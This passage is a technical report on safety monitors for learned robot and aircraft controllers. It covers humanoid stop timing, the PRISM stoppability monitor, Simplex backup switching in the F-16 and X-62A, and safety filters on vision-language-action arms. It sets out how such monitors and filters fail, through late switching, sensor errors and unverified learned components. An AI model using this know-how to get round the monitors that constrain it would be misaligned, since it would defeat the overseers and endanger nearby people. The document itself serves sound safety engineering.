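| Dangerous area stays put | 1,920 mm | 2,165 mm |
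| Robot approaches, by the formula in Pilz's guide | 2,230 mm | 2,551 mm |
| Robot approaches, by Ding and colleagues' formula | 2,730 mm | 3,051 mm |

The arm needed a distance of only 866 mm. Even the shortest distance here exceeds the cell's 1.5-metre width, so a curtain along a long side would have to stand outside the cell. The two formulas for an approaching robot give results half a metre apart because Ding and colleagues assume full speed for the whole response time and then add the braking distance, whereas Pilz's formula subtracts the distance saved by braking. In the actual cell, Ding and colleagues limit the robot's approach by fixing its stopping places and commanded speed.

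None of these figures allows for a fall. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, so it could reach roughly that much further if it fell towards the curtain.

Better safety equipment would barely shorten the distances. If every step before the robot took no time, the lower total would drop by 100 ms and the curtain could move in by 160 mm. Most of the delay is the time the robot itself takes to stop, which engineers can measure but cannot yet certify.

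### Stopping in mid-step

How quickly the robot can stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, because they give it a wide base. When one foot is in the air, it usually cannot freeze and has to put that foot down where it will halt the body's forward motion.

A simple model of walking gives the place. If the robot's centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v, the foot has to support the robot at a distance of

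v√(h/g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call this the capture point. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres up, moving at 0.5 metres per second, it lies 13 cm ahead. At 1 metre per second it lies 27 cm ahead. If the toes of the standing foot reach only 10 cm ahead, the robot must finish its step before it can stand still. The light curtain's distance therefore has to allow for the slowest case, a stop that begins on one leg.

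Braking harder shortens an arm's stopping distance, but on a humanoid it works only up to a point, because if the feet stop too abruptly, the upper body keeps moving and tips over the toes. The designer has to find the quickest stop from which the robot can still recover its balance. Walking more slowly makes this easier, since the distance to the capture point shrinks in proportion to speed.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the result to a category 1 stop, which ends with the power off. Category 2 may be a closer match because the G1 needs power to keep standing, but no certified component on the robot performs the standstill check that category 2 requires.

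### Twelve lost connections

If the radio link fails, the watchdog should stop the robot even though no stop message arrives. Ding and colleagues tested this while the robot was moving by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the cable behind it, or stopping the safety PLC's processor. They ran three trials of each failure. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell.

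The results fit the timing table fairly well. The watchdog limit and the highest values for reception and stopping add up to 1.21 seconds, and the slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer. Twelve trials are also too few to rule out falls. Even if the robot fell in 22% of such stops, twelve trials would pass without a fall about one time in twenty.

The same fault made an earlier version of Digit fall, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. The robot had lost communication with a safety controller that the company had added outside it. Agility then put a safety PLC on board and added a category 1 stop, which should bring Digit to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept the deployed robots behind barriers.

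Several of the Siemens tests remain to be done. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials of each of eight scenarios, including a person entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They left the following for a later study:

- how stopping distance changes with walking speed
- how often the system stops without good reason
- how reliably it restarts after repeated stops
- how much packet loss the watchdog tolerates

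They also have not yet calculated failure rates for the curtain and PLC in this cell. The missing stopping-distance curve matters most, because an integrator needs it to trade off walking speed against the position of the curtain.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) presents PRISM, a method for training a neural network to answer this question while the robot works: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens cell.

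The safe set for a car heading towards a wall follows from one line of algebra, but nobody can write such a formula for a G1, which has 29 joints and feet that keep making and breaking contact with the floor. So PRISM estimates the probability that a fixed stopping controller, starting from the robot's current state, will bring it to a standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a collision or an overstretched joint. The robot counts as stoppable if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

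The training data come from simulation. The researchers record the robot doing its task, load moments from the recording into a simulator, trigger the stop at each one and note whether it succeeds. A network trained on enough of these outcomes learns to estimate the probability that the stop will succeed. Most moments are easy, so PRISM works in rounds. It starts with three recordings and adds three more per round, taking many samples from the stretches where the current network makes large errors and few from the rest.

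The table gives results from several separate experiments.

| Experiment | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM sampling, 7,339 training examples | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 7,212 examples | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even sampling, 12,564 examples | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
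| Simulation, floor with higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Five task runs recorded on a physical G1 | 94.1% | 70.0% |

PRISM's sampling clearly saves data, nearly matching even sampling with about 40% fewer examples. The evidence that it would keep people safe is weaker. For the physical robot, the correct answers also came from the simulator, where the researchers replayed the recorded states and ran the stop. The 94.1% therefore measures agreement with the simulator, and would be too high if real stops fail in ways that the simulator does not reproduce.

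Most of the failures that the network learned to recognise were collisions rather than falls. The stopping controller has no information about the surroundings, and in a typical unsafe stop in this task, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. The network's danger score rose while the robot picked up or put down the object and stayed low during steady walking, so the network may mostly have learned which parts of the job happen close to the conveyor.

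The friction experiment is more relevant to stops in mid-step. On a floor with higher friction, the feet slip less, so a hard stop tips the robot over the edge of its feet. More states became unstoppable and the network detected fewer of them, so undetected unstoppable states rose from 3.4% to 9.3% of all states.

### What a learned guard adds and costs

A monitor like PRISM could help a robot avoid states from which a stop would fail, for example by slowing down as it approaches one. It could also show engineers where the stopping controller is weak so that they could retrain it. A fixed rule that covered every pose would probably have to be so cautious that the robot could hardly work.

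The monitor has a similar problem at its most cautious setting. In the evenly sampled simulation data, about 28% of moments were unstoppable. If the same share applied in service, the monitor would flag nearly all of those moments and 38% of the rest, which together make up more than half of the task. Stopping at every flag would make the robot useless and might also be unsafe, because a flag means that a stop from that state is likely to go wrong.

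Designers also have to decide what happens if somebody breaks the light curtain while the monitor predicts a bad stop. Waiting half a second for a better moment might prevent a fall, but it would let a learned component delay a certified safety signal. The delay would add 800 mm to the required separation, and the monitor would become part of the safety function without having a failure rate of its own. Designers can avoid this by letting the monitor only slow the robot down or request extra stops, but the robot will then sometimes fall when a short wait would have prevented it.

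Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unstoppable states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, a safety integrity level roughly equivalent to PL d. This confuses the share of states recognised with the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For a function in constant use, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unstoppable state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would miss one about every 160 hours. Many of those misses would be harmless because nobody needed a stop at that moment, but closing a gap of several thousandfold would take a separate argument. The later Siemens study, which shares three authors with this one, more carefully concludes that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself supply the failure rate that certification needs.

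The need for retraining is another drawback. PRISM's predictions apply to one task, one workplace and one stopping controller, so changing any of them requires new simulations and a new test. The safety controllers described earlier, by contrast, need no new check when the learned policy changes. The monitor and the balancing policy may also fail together if shared sensors give both of them wrong information about the floor.

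Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and that it can respond by stopping or sitting down. Sitting is a sensible choice because a robot that is stably seated could lose power without falling far. But the robot still needs its balance controller to sit down, and it now also depends on a learned model to detect people. Agility says that AI used for safety needs to have its performance measured, including how well it detects its own failures, and needs continued monitoring once robots are in service.

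### The standard in preparation

No published safety standard covers an industrial robot that has to balance, according to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British manufacturing trade body. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes such robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

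ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the drafting, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. ISO's June 2026 bulletin (ISO, 2026) lists the text as a committee draft, which the technical committee reviews. The next version needs approval from at least 75% of the national standards bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to another vote. Until then, the requirements may change, and a manufacturer cannot certify a robot to them. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

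The scope published by ISO covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robots may have any number of legs, wheels and arms, so the scope includes two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids. It is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It excludes household robots, robots that a person steers continuously, and dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids.

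Part 1 covers the robot, and ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integrating it into an application. A rule for positioning the Siemens light curtain would most naturally belong in Part 2, while Part 1 could specify what a robot maker has to show about a balanced stop. Novanta says the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That approach would allow a learned balancing policy if its maker could produce the evidence.

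On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including electrical and mechanical safety requirements for humanoids (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ministry is asking whether to start work on these standards, so their technical requirements are still to come.

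## A learned agent flying a fighter aircraft with a backup controller

A fighter aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but a simple manoeuvre will usually take it away from the ground. Engineers can test a backup controller for that manoeuvre far more thoroughly than any learned policy. A learned policy that chooses its own manoeuvres, which the US Air Force calls an agent, can then fly the aircraft as long as the backup controller could still recover it.

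### One more control period

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. The name goes back to a 1998 conference paper, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who helped to write an aviation standard on the subject. The design has four parts: an unverified controller (here the learned policy), a verified backup controller, a monitor and a switch. They go through the same steps in every control period:

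1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the end of the period.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and the backup takes over at once.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the rule formally. Let R be the safe set for the particular backup in use, and f(s, a) the state that command a leads to from state s in one period. The policy keeps control only while

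f(s, a) ∈ R

A machine with weaker brakes has a smaller R and switches sooner.

One example in the paper is a ground rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as possible. Suppose the rover drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 m/s² and has a control period of 0.1 seconds. Its braking distance is v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 metre. In one more period under the policy it would cover 0.2 metres, so the policy may continue only if the wall is at least 1.2 metres away.

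That figure applies when the policy keeps the rover's speed constant. If the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the rover covers 0.21 metres in the period and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs 1.21 metres to stop, so the limit for that command is 1.42 metres. A monitor that receives the rover's state but not the proposed command must always use the larger figure.

### When the switch comes late

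The rule has no safety margin. A rover exactly 1.2 metres from the wall passes the check, drives on for one period, fails the next check at 1 metre and stops just as it reaches the wall. If the message to switch arrives late, the rover hits the wall.

| Delay in switching | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m | 0 |
| 1 period | 0.8 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 2 periods | 0.6 m | 1.3 m/s |
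| 5 periods | 0 | 2.0 m/s |

One missed message is enough to cause a collision at almost half the original speed. Designers therefore have to add 0.2 metres for every period a message may be late. False sensor data can defeat the rule even when messages arrive on time.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots with backup controllers, checks two periods ahead instead of one and allows for any command the policy might give in that time. This would raise the rover's limit to 1.88 metres. The safety proof assumes that the backup runs at least once in every period.

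Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of drone flight. Backups took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough, which broke an assumption of the proof. If the 109 takeovers don't include the crashes, about a quarter of the switches failed. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent such crashes, but they left that test for later.

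### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best evidence that switching works at flying speed comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014. Here the unverified controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet per second, so a delay of about three seconds would have used up the whole margin.

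The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The rescues are strong evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works, but they don't show how often the system took over needlessly or failed to take over when it should have.

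Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service. Even if all of them succeeded, the team could conclude from the 3/λ reasoning only that fewer than about one recovery in 530 would fail. The team would have learned little about recoveries from many more hours of ordinary flying, so it made sense to trigger them on purpose.

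Switching too early is also a fault. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would disrupt their flights. Pilots can also turn the system off, and might do so if it interfered too often, which would leave them unprotected.

Auto GCAS can intervene late because the ground stays still and the aircraft carries a digital map of it. In a dogfight, the main hazard is another aircraft whose pilot is trying to be unpredictable.

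### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In December 2022, learned agents flew it 12 times against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes.

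The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent without relying on it, but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler mentions no automatic monitor. In Simplex terms, the safety pilots were the monitor, the switch and the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues say that flight tests of autonomous aircraft usually rely on a human safety pilot.

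The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. In that time a safety pilot would have had to notice a wrong turn, disengage the agent and move a heavy aircraft out of the way. The safety pilots were probably a good defence against errors that developed over several seconds, but for sudden errors during a close pass, the team must have relied more on the planned separation and on what it had learned from the gentler manoeuvres.

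The absence of takeovers is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if pilots needed to take over in 13% of flights, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no takeovers in 21 flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots on board switched between agents to compare them. Engineers also changed the software throughout, so the flights did not test a single fixed agent.

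The Test Pilot School flew the aircraft with its safety pilots, and in that sense it owned the monitor. Its engineers, including chief test pilot William Gray, updated the software on the aircraft. The wider team that developed the software included DARPA, Lockheed Martin, Shield AI, EpiSci and several other partners.

The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight. In a strict Simplex design, the team could have replaced an agent without verifying the backup again, and retested only how well the new agent fought. But Kohler does not separate changes to the agents from changes to other flight-critical software, which would have needed their own safety tests. With a human pilot as the backup, the team also has to recheck whether the pilot can still recover the aircraft, because a new agent that turns harder leaves less time to do so. DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the team found differences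 between simulated and real flight, so it could not settle such questions by simulation alone.

Auto GCAS has clearer owners. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it together, and pilots cannot rewrite it. When squadrons find a problem, the flight-test team at Edwards Air Force Base tests the fix, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

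The standards body ASTM International has turned the Simplex design into requirements for aircraft makers. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft, but it allows a human to act as either the unverified controller or the backup, so it can describe both Auto GCAS and the X-62A.

F3269 adds a fifth part, the input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses them. It also defines two boundaries, while the rover had only one. Crossing the inner boundary triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The designer has to place them far enough apart for the whole recovery, including the time to detect the problem, choose a backup and start it. For the rover, this calculation would include the message delays from the start.

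Designers must also determine the system's coverage, which means the conditions where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. Suppose engineers have verified the rover's brakes only on dry concrete, and its range sensor cannot detect glass. The system then covers only dry concrete in places without glass walls, and F3269 forbids using the rover anywhere else.

Several other requirements match the properties of a good guard. Only the monitor may control the switch, and the switch must always pass on commands from exactly one source, which would rule out the second channel that lets programs bypass the Nav2 monitor. The monitor, switch and backup must also meet the level of assurance that the policy's job requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a faulty autopilot could crash the aircraft, its guard needs the highest level, even though the autopilot itself has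 none.

F3269 is less strict about needless takeovers and rapid switching back and forth. It says designers "should" avoid them, which is a recommendation and not a requirement for compliance. One aim of the 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the unverified controller after certification with as little recertification as possible. The edition also warns against using the backup to make up for a badly designed controller.

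### Verifying the backup or checking its plan

The classic Simplex design depends on a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. The proof is easy for a rover that brakes in a straight line. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out that no direct method of proof exists for machines with more complicated motion, including most aircraft. They instead leave the backup unverified and check each of its plans during operation.

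Each period, the policy proposes a command and the backup plans how to continue safely from there. For the rover, the plan might be to drive on for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and the rover carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the rover carries out the next command of the previously stored plan.

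The safety proof is that the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one to follow. The backup controller can be wrong or fail to respond without endangering anyone. It is now on the untrusted side of the trust boundary, and safety depends entirely on the monitor and its model of the machine.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this in simulations of F-16s that start on a large circle and all fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft at a time. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

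| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with plan checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the first and last rows, plan checking made an unreliable backup safe. In the middle row, the networks alone were already safe with four aircraft but forced them into wide detours. Plan checking let the aircraft stay much closer to their intended paths.

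Computing time is one of two practical doubts the simulations leave. On a laptop, the flight model ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of each aircraft's flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, and aircraft often need longer than that to turn away from each other. Late checks would not cause a collision, but the aircraft would spend more time following old plans. Faster code or more processors would help.

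The other doubt is whether the model applies to a dogfight. In the simulation, the monitor checked one joint plan for all the aircraft, and every aircraft followed it. An opponent in a dogfight wouldn't follow such a plan, so the monitor would have to allow for everything the opponent might do. At close range, there may be no plan that is safe against all of those possibilities.

Verifying the backup beforehand therefore seems better when the computer is small and engineers can describe the hazard in advance, as they can with terrain. Checking plans suits machines with plenty of computing power and surroundings that a model can predict. Both methods depend on a model, so either can fail if its model is wrong.

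### Choosing among several backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do the slow calculations in advance so that the robot needs only a quick lookup at run time. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. They chose two backup controllers from 24 candidates. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from a wider range of positions, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner.

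A laptop took about 100 minutes per backup to calculate the positions and headings from which that backup could recover the robot on bends of different sharpness. The monitor looks up the relevant results as the robot drives. The policy keeps control while at least one backup could recover the robot. When none could, the last backup that was able to takes over, and the monitor may later switch to a faster backup. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

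The researchers tested the switching by reversing the main controller's steering commands. In simulations that used the same equations as the calculations, looking one period ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path. On the physical robot, the same setting failed badly. The table gives the largest deviation on circles of three sizes.

| Look-ahead | Wide-range backup | Fast backup | Both backups |
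|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the monitor switched too late to save the robot. A longer look-ahead made up for this, but the researchers found the right length by experiment, and the proof does not cover it. A heavier load or wet pavement might need a different length.

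At ten periods, each backup kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the robot exceeded it when both were available. The violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the fast backup. Having a choice of backups lets the policy keep control for longer, but here it also allowed the monitor to select the wrong one.

Finally, Jäger and colleagues had a neural network drive the robot after training it on recordings of a person driving. With a look-ahead of 12 periods, the robot needed about one brief takeover per run and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The three runs show that the system can work on a real route, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

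### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but it means that a single doubtful command ends the mission. The rover example shows that handing control back is harder than it looks.

Suppose the rover starts braking 1.19 metres from the wall. After one period it has slowed to 1.8 metres per second and is 1 metre away. The switching limit at that speed is 0.99 metres, so a monitor that used the same rule for taking and returning control would hand control back to the policy at once. If the policy speeds up again, the backup has to step in a moment later, and the two can alternate several times a second, making the robot move in jerks. A safety filter can chatter in a similar way.

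The usual remedy is to return control to the policy only when the rover has some extra room. If the monitor requires 0.1 metres beyond the limit, the rover brakes for 0.6 seconds and slows to 0.8 metres per second before the policy regains control. If it requires 0.2 metres, the policy never regains control, because the rover stops 0.19 metres from the wall and a backup that can only brake cannot move it farther away. Desai and colleagues avoid this by requiring a backup that eventually brings the robot to a state where returning control is safe. In one of their tests, the drone took 10 seconds to fly a route with the unverified controller alone, 24 with the backup alone, and 14 with switching in both directions.

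Phan and colleagues offer a second rule, under which the system simulates the policy for several periods and returns control to it only if it would not trigger another switch to the backup. This rule checks the policy's likely behaviour as well as the robot's position. They also retrain the policy while the backup is in control, to make the policy less likely to repeat the mistake.

Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain, according to the worked example in F3269. The pilot may still be unconscious at that point, because the condition depends only on the aircraft's path. If the aircraft dives again, the system has to recover it again. A learned agent that had not changed since its last mistake would also need another recovery if it met the same situation again.

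## A vision-language-action model whose motions are corrected by a safety filter

Switching to a backup controller suits machines that are rarely in danger. A robot arm on a crowded table is nearly always within a few centimetres of something it should not touch, so a backup that took over each time would rarely let the learned policy act. A safety filter leaves the policy in control and corrects its commands. Since late 2025, several research groups have fitted such filters to vision-language-action models.

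### How the filter corrects a command

The filter needs a measure of how safe the robot is at each moment. Engineers call this measure a control barrier function and write it h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. They choose it so that h is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is then every state with

h(x) ≥ 0

For an arm near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

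dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the gain α, which has units of "per second". When h is large, it can fall quickly, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as h does. At h = 0 it cannot fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

A command u that meets this condition goes through unchanged. If the policy's command would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not:

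minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This small optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly because dh/dt depends linearly on the commanded velocity. The filter for VLA models in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command, roughly a fiftieth of the time the VLA model takes.

Suppose a gripper is 0.20 metres from an obstacle, the gain is 1 per second, and the policy commands 0.50 metres per second straight towards the obstacle. The distance falls at the gripper's speed u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh = 0.20 metres per second, and the filter reduces the command to that speed. If the policy keeps commanding 0.50, the distance after t seconds is 0.20e^(−t) metres, which is 7 cm after one second, 1 cm after three, and never zero. This assumes that the arm follows the corrected velocity closely.

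### A distance that is 5 cm too long

Now suppose the vision system places the obstacle 5 cm too far away, so that the true distance is 0.15 metres when the filter receives 0.20. The filter again allows 0.20 metres per second. After 1.4 seconds, the measured distance has shrunk to 5 cm and the true distance to zero. The gripper touches the obstacle at 0.05 metres per second, and the filter lets it keep pushing. The calculated h stays positive, as it would in a safe run. Hu and colleagues offer a plot in which h stays above zero as evidence for their filter. The plot confirms that the solver enforced the condition, but not that the distances were right.

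The gain α determines how much such an error matters. At contact, the measured distance is still 5 cm, so the filter allows any speed up to α × 5 cm.

| Gain | Measured distance at which the filter starts to slow a 0.50 m/s command | Speed at contact with a 5 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 50 cm | 0.05 m/s |
| 5 per second | 10 cm | 0.25 m/s |
| 10 per second | 5 cm | 0.50 m/s |

A high gain lets an arm work close to objects without constant braking, and Hu and colleagues use a gain of 10 per second. In this example, a filter with that gain would not slow the arm before it hit the obstacle.

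*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a median error of about 2 cm for stationary objects and nearly 5 cm for moving ones, so an error of 5 cm is realistic. Subtracting 5 cm from every measured distance prevents contact as long as no error is larger. But if a measured distance is already 5 cm too short, the arm stops 10 cm farther from the obstacle than it needs to, and an object close to the obstacle may be out of reach.

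### Safe runs that no longer finish the task

A safety filter can prevent every collision and still leave the robot unable to do its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues measured this effect on a physical Franka arm in their InteR-VLA project (*Intervention-Robust VLA*, 2026). They used two VLA models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket in one task and push a drawer shut in the other. An obstacle stood on the direct path in every run.

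The models learned by imitating people who steered the arm remotely. Each version trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and 150 more of one kind:

- **Ordinary:** the arm takes the direct path, with obstacles nearby but not in the way.
- **Varied paths:** there are no obstacles, and the arm takes curved routes or routes shifted to the left or right.
- **Detours:** an obstacle blocks the way, and the arm goes over it or around either side.

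The table gives the share of runs that finished the task, out of 20 for each figure.

| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied paths, with filter | Detours, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, including those in which it finished the task, and in none of the 240 filtered runs in the table. By the 3/λ reasoning, this puts the collision rate with the filter below about 1.2% for these tasks and obstacles.

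With π0.5, the filter caused runs that would have succeeded unsafely to fail safely. The arm finished the sponge task once instead of six times, and the drawer task once instead of nine times. GR00T N1.5 was less affected, with sponge successes rising from seven to eight and drawer successes falling from fourteen to eight. It is unclear why the two models differ, but an integrator could not predict how much a filter would reduce one model's task success from tests on another.

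Huang and colleagues explain the failures by where the filter sends the arm. A model trained on direct paths has no examples of how to continue from a position off to the side, so after a correction its next commands are unreliable. Demonstrations that pass through more of the workspace should help. Let β be the share of new demonstrations in the training data, and let D measure how much the positions in a set of demonstrations differ from those the filtered robot visits. Then

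D(mixture) ≤ (1 − β) × D(old) + β × D(new)

If D is 1.6 for the old demonstrations and 0.8 for the new ones, and β is 0.75, the mixture's difference is at most 1.0. The inequality always holds, but nobody can calculate D before running the filtered robot, so finding out whether a given set of demonstrations helps requires an experiment.

The experiments support the explanation quite well. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still finished the sponge task safely in at least half the runs if the demonstrations were varied or included detours, compared with 5% if they were ordinary. The benefit of detours also carried over between tasks. After training on detours for the sponge and only direct paths for the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs. The demonstrators worked without the filter, so this method differs from training a policy while the filter is active.

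The filter was still necessary with better demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the π0.5 model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs, and the one trained on detours did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter back on, both models reached 100%.

### From a camera image to a barrier

The filter in these experiments follows the design of Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, which turns camera images into a barrier in four steps:

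1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the arm.
2. A second model finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Software converts the depth readings inside the box into points in space. It discards the 20% farthest from the centre as likely errors and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid stands for the gripper, and h measures the gap between the two.

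To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 16 simulated household tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle beside the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Running each version 50 times gave 1,600 runs. AEGIS raised π0.5's share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. In a simpler setting where the gripper could not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

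Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% with rotation, whereas π0.5 got much worse with a filter in the InteR-VLA experiments. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm on SafeLIBERO often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target. But on the benchmark's longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The researchers also saw the filter lift the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

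Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists AEGIS's results for each task without gripper rotation. These are the collision-free shares for the four LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket.

| Task | Obstacle beside the target | Obstacle in the path |
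|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 100% |
| 3 | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 48% | 70% |

In the second task, the robot completed the job in 92% of runs in both versions, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed the difference. Obstacles beside the target were harder here, perhaps because the gripper has to come within a few centimetres of them, but the pattern is reversed in another group of tasks, with 92% beside the target and 71% in the path. An integrator would have to test each task and layout separately.

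### A learned component on the trusted side

The quadratic program is short and deterministic, so an engineer can check it completely. But all its information about the obstacle comes from the vision models. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the models identify it correctly, step 3 keeps the right points, and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real shapes.

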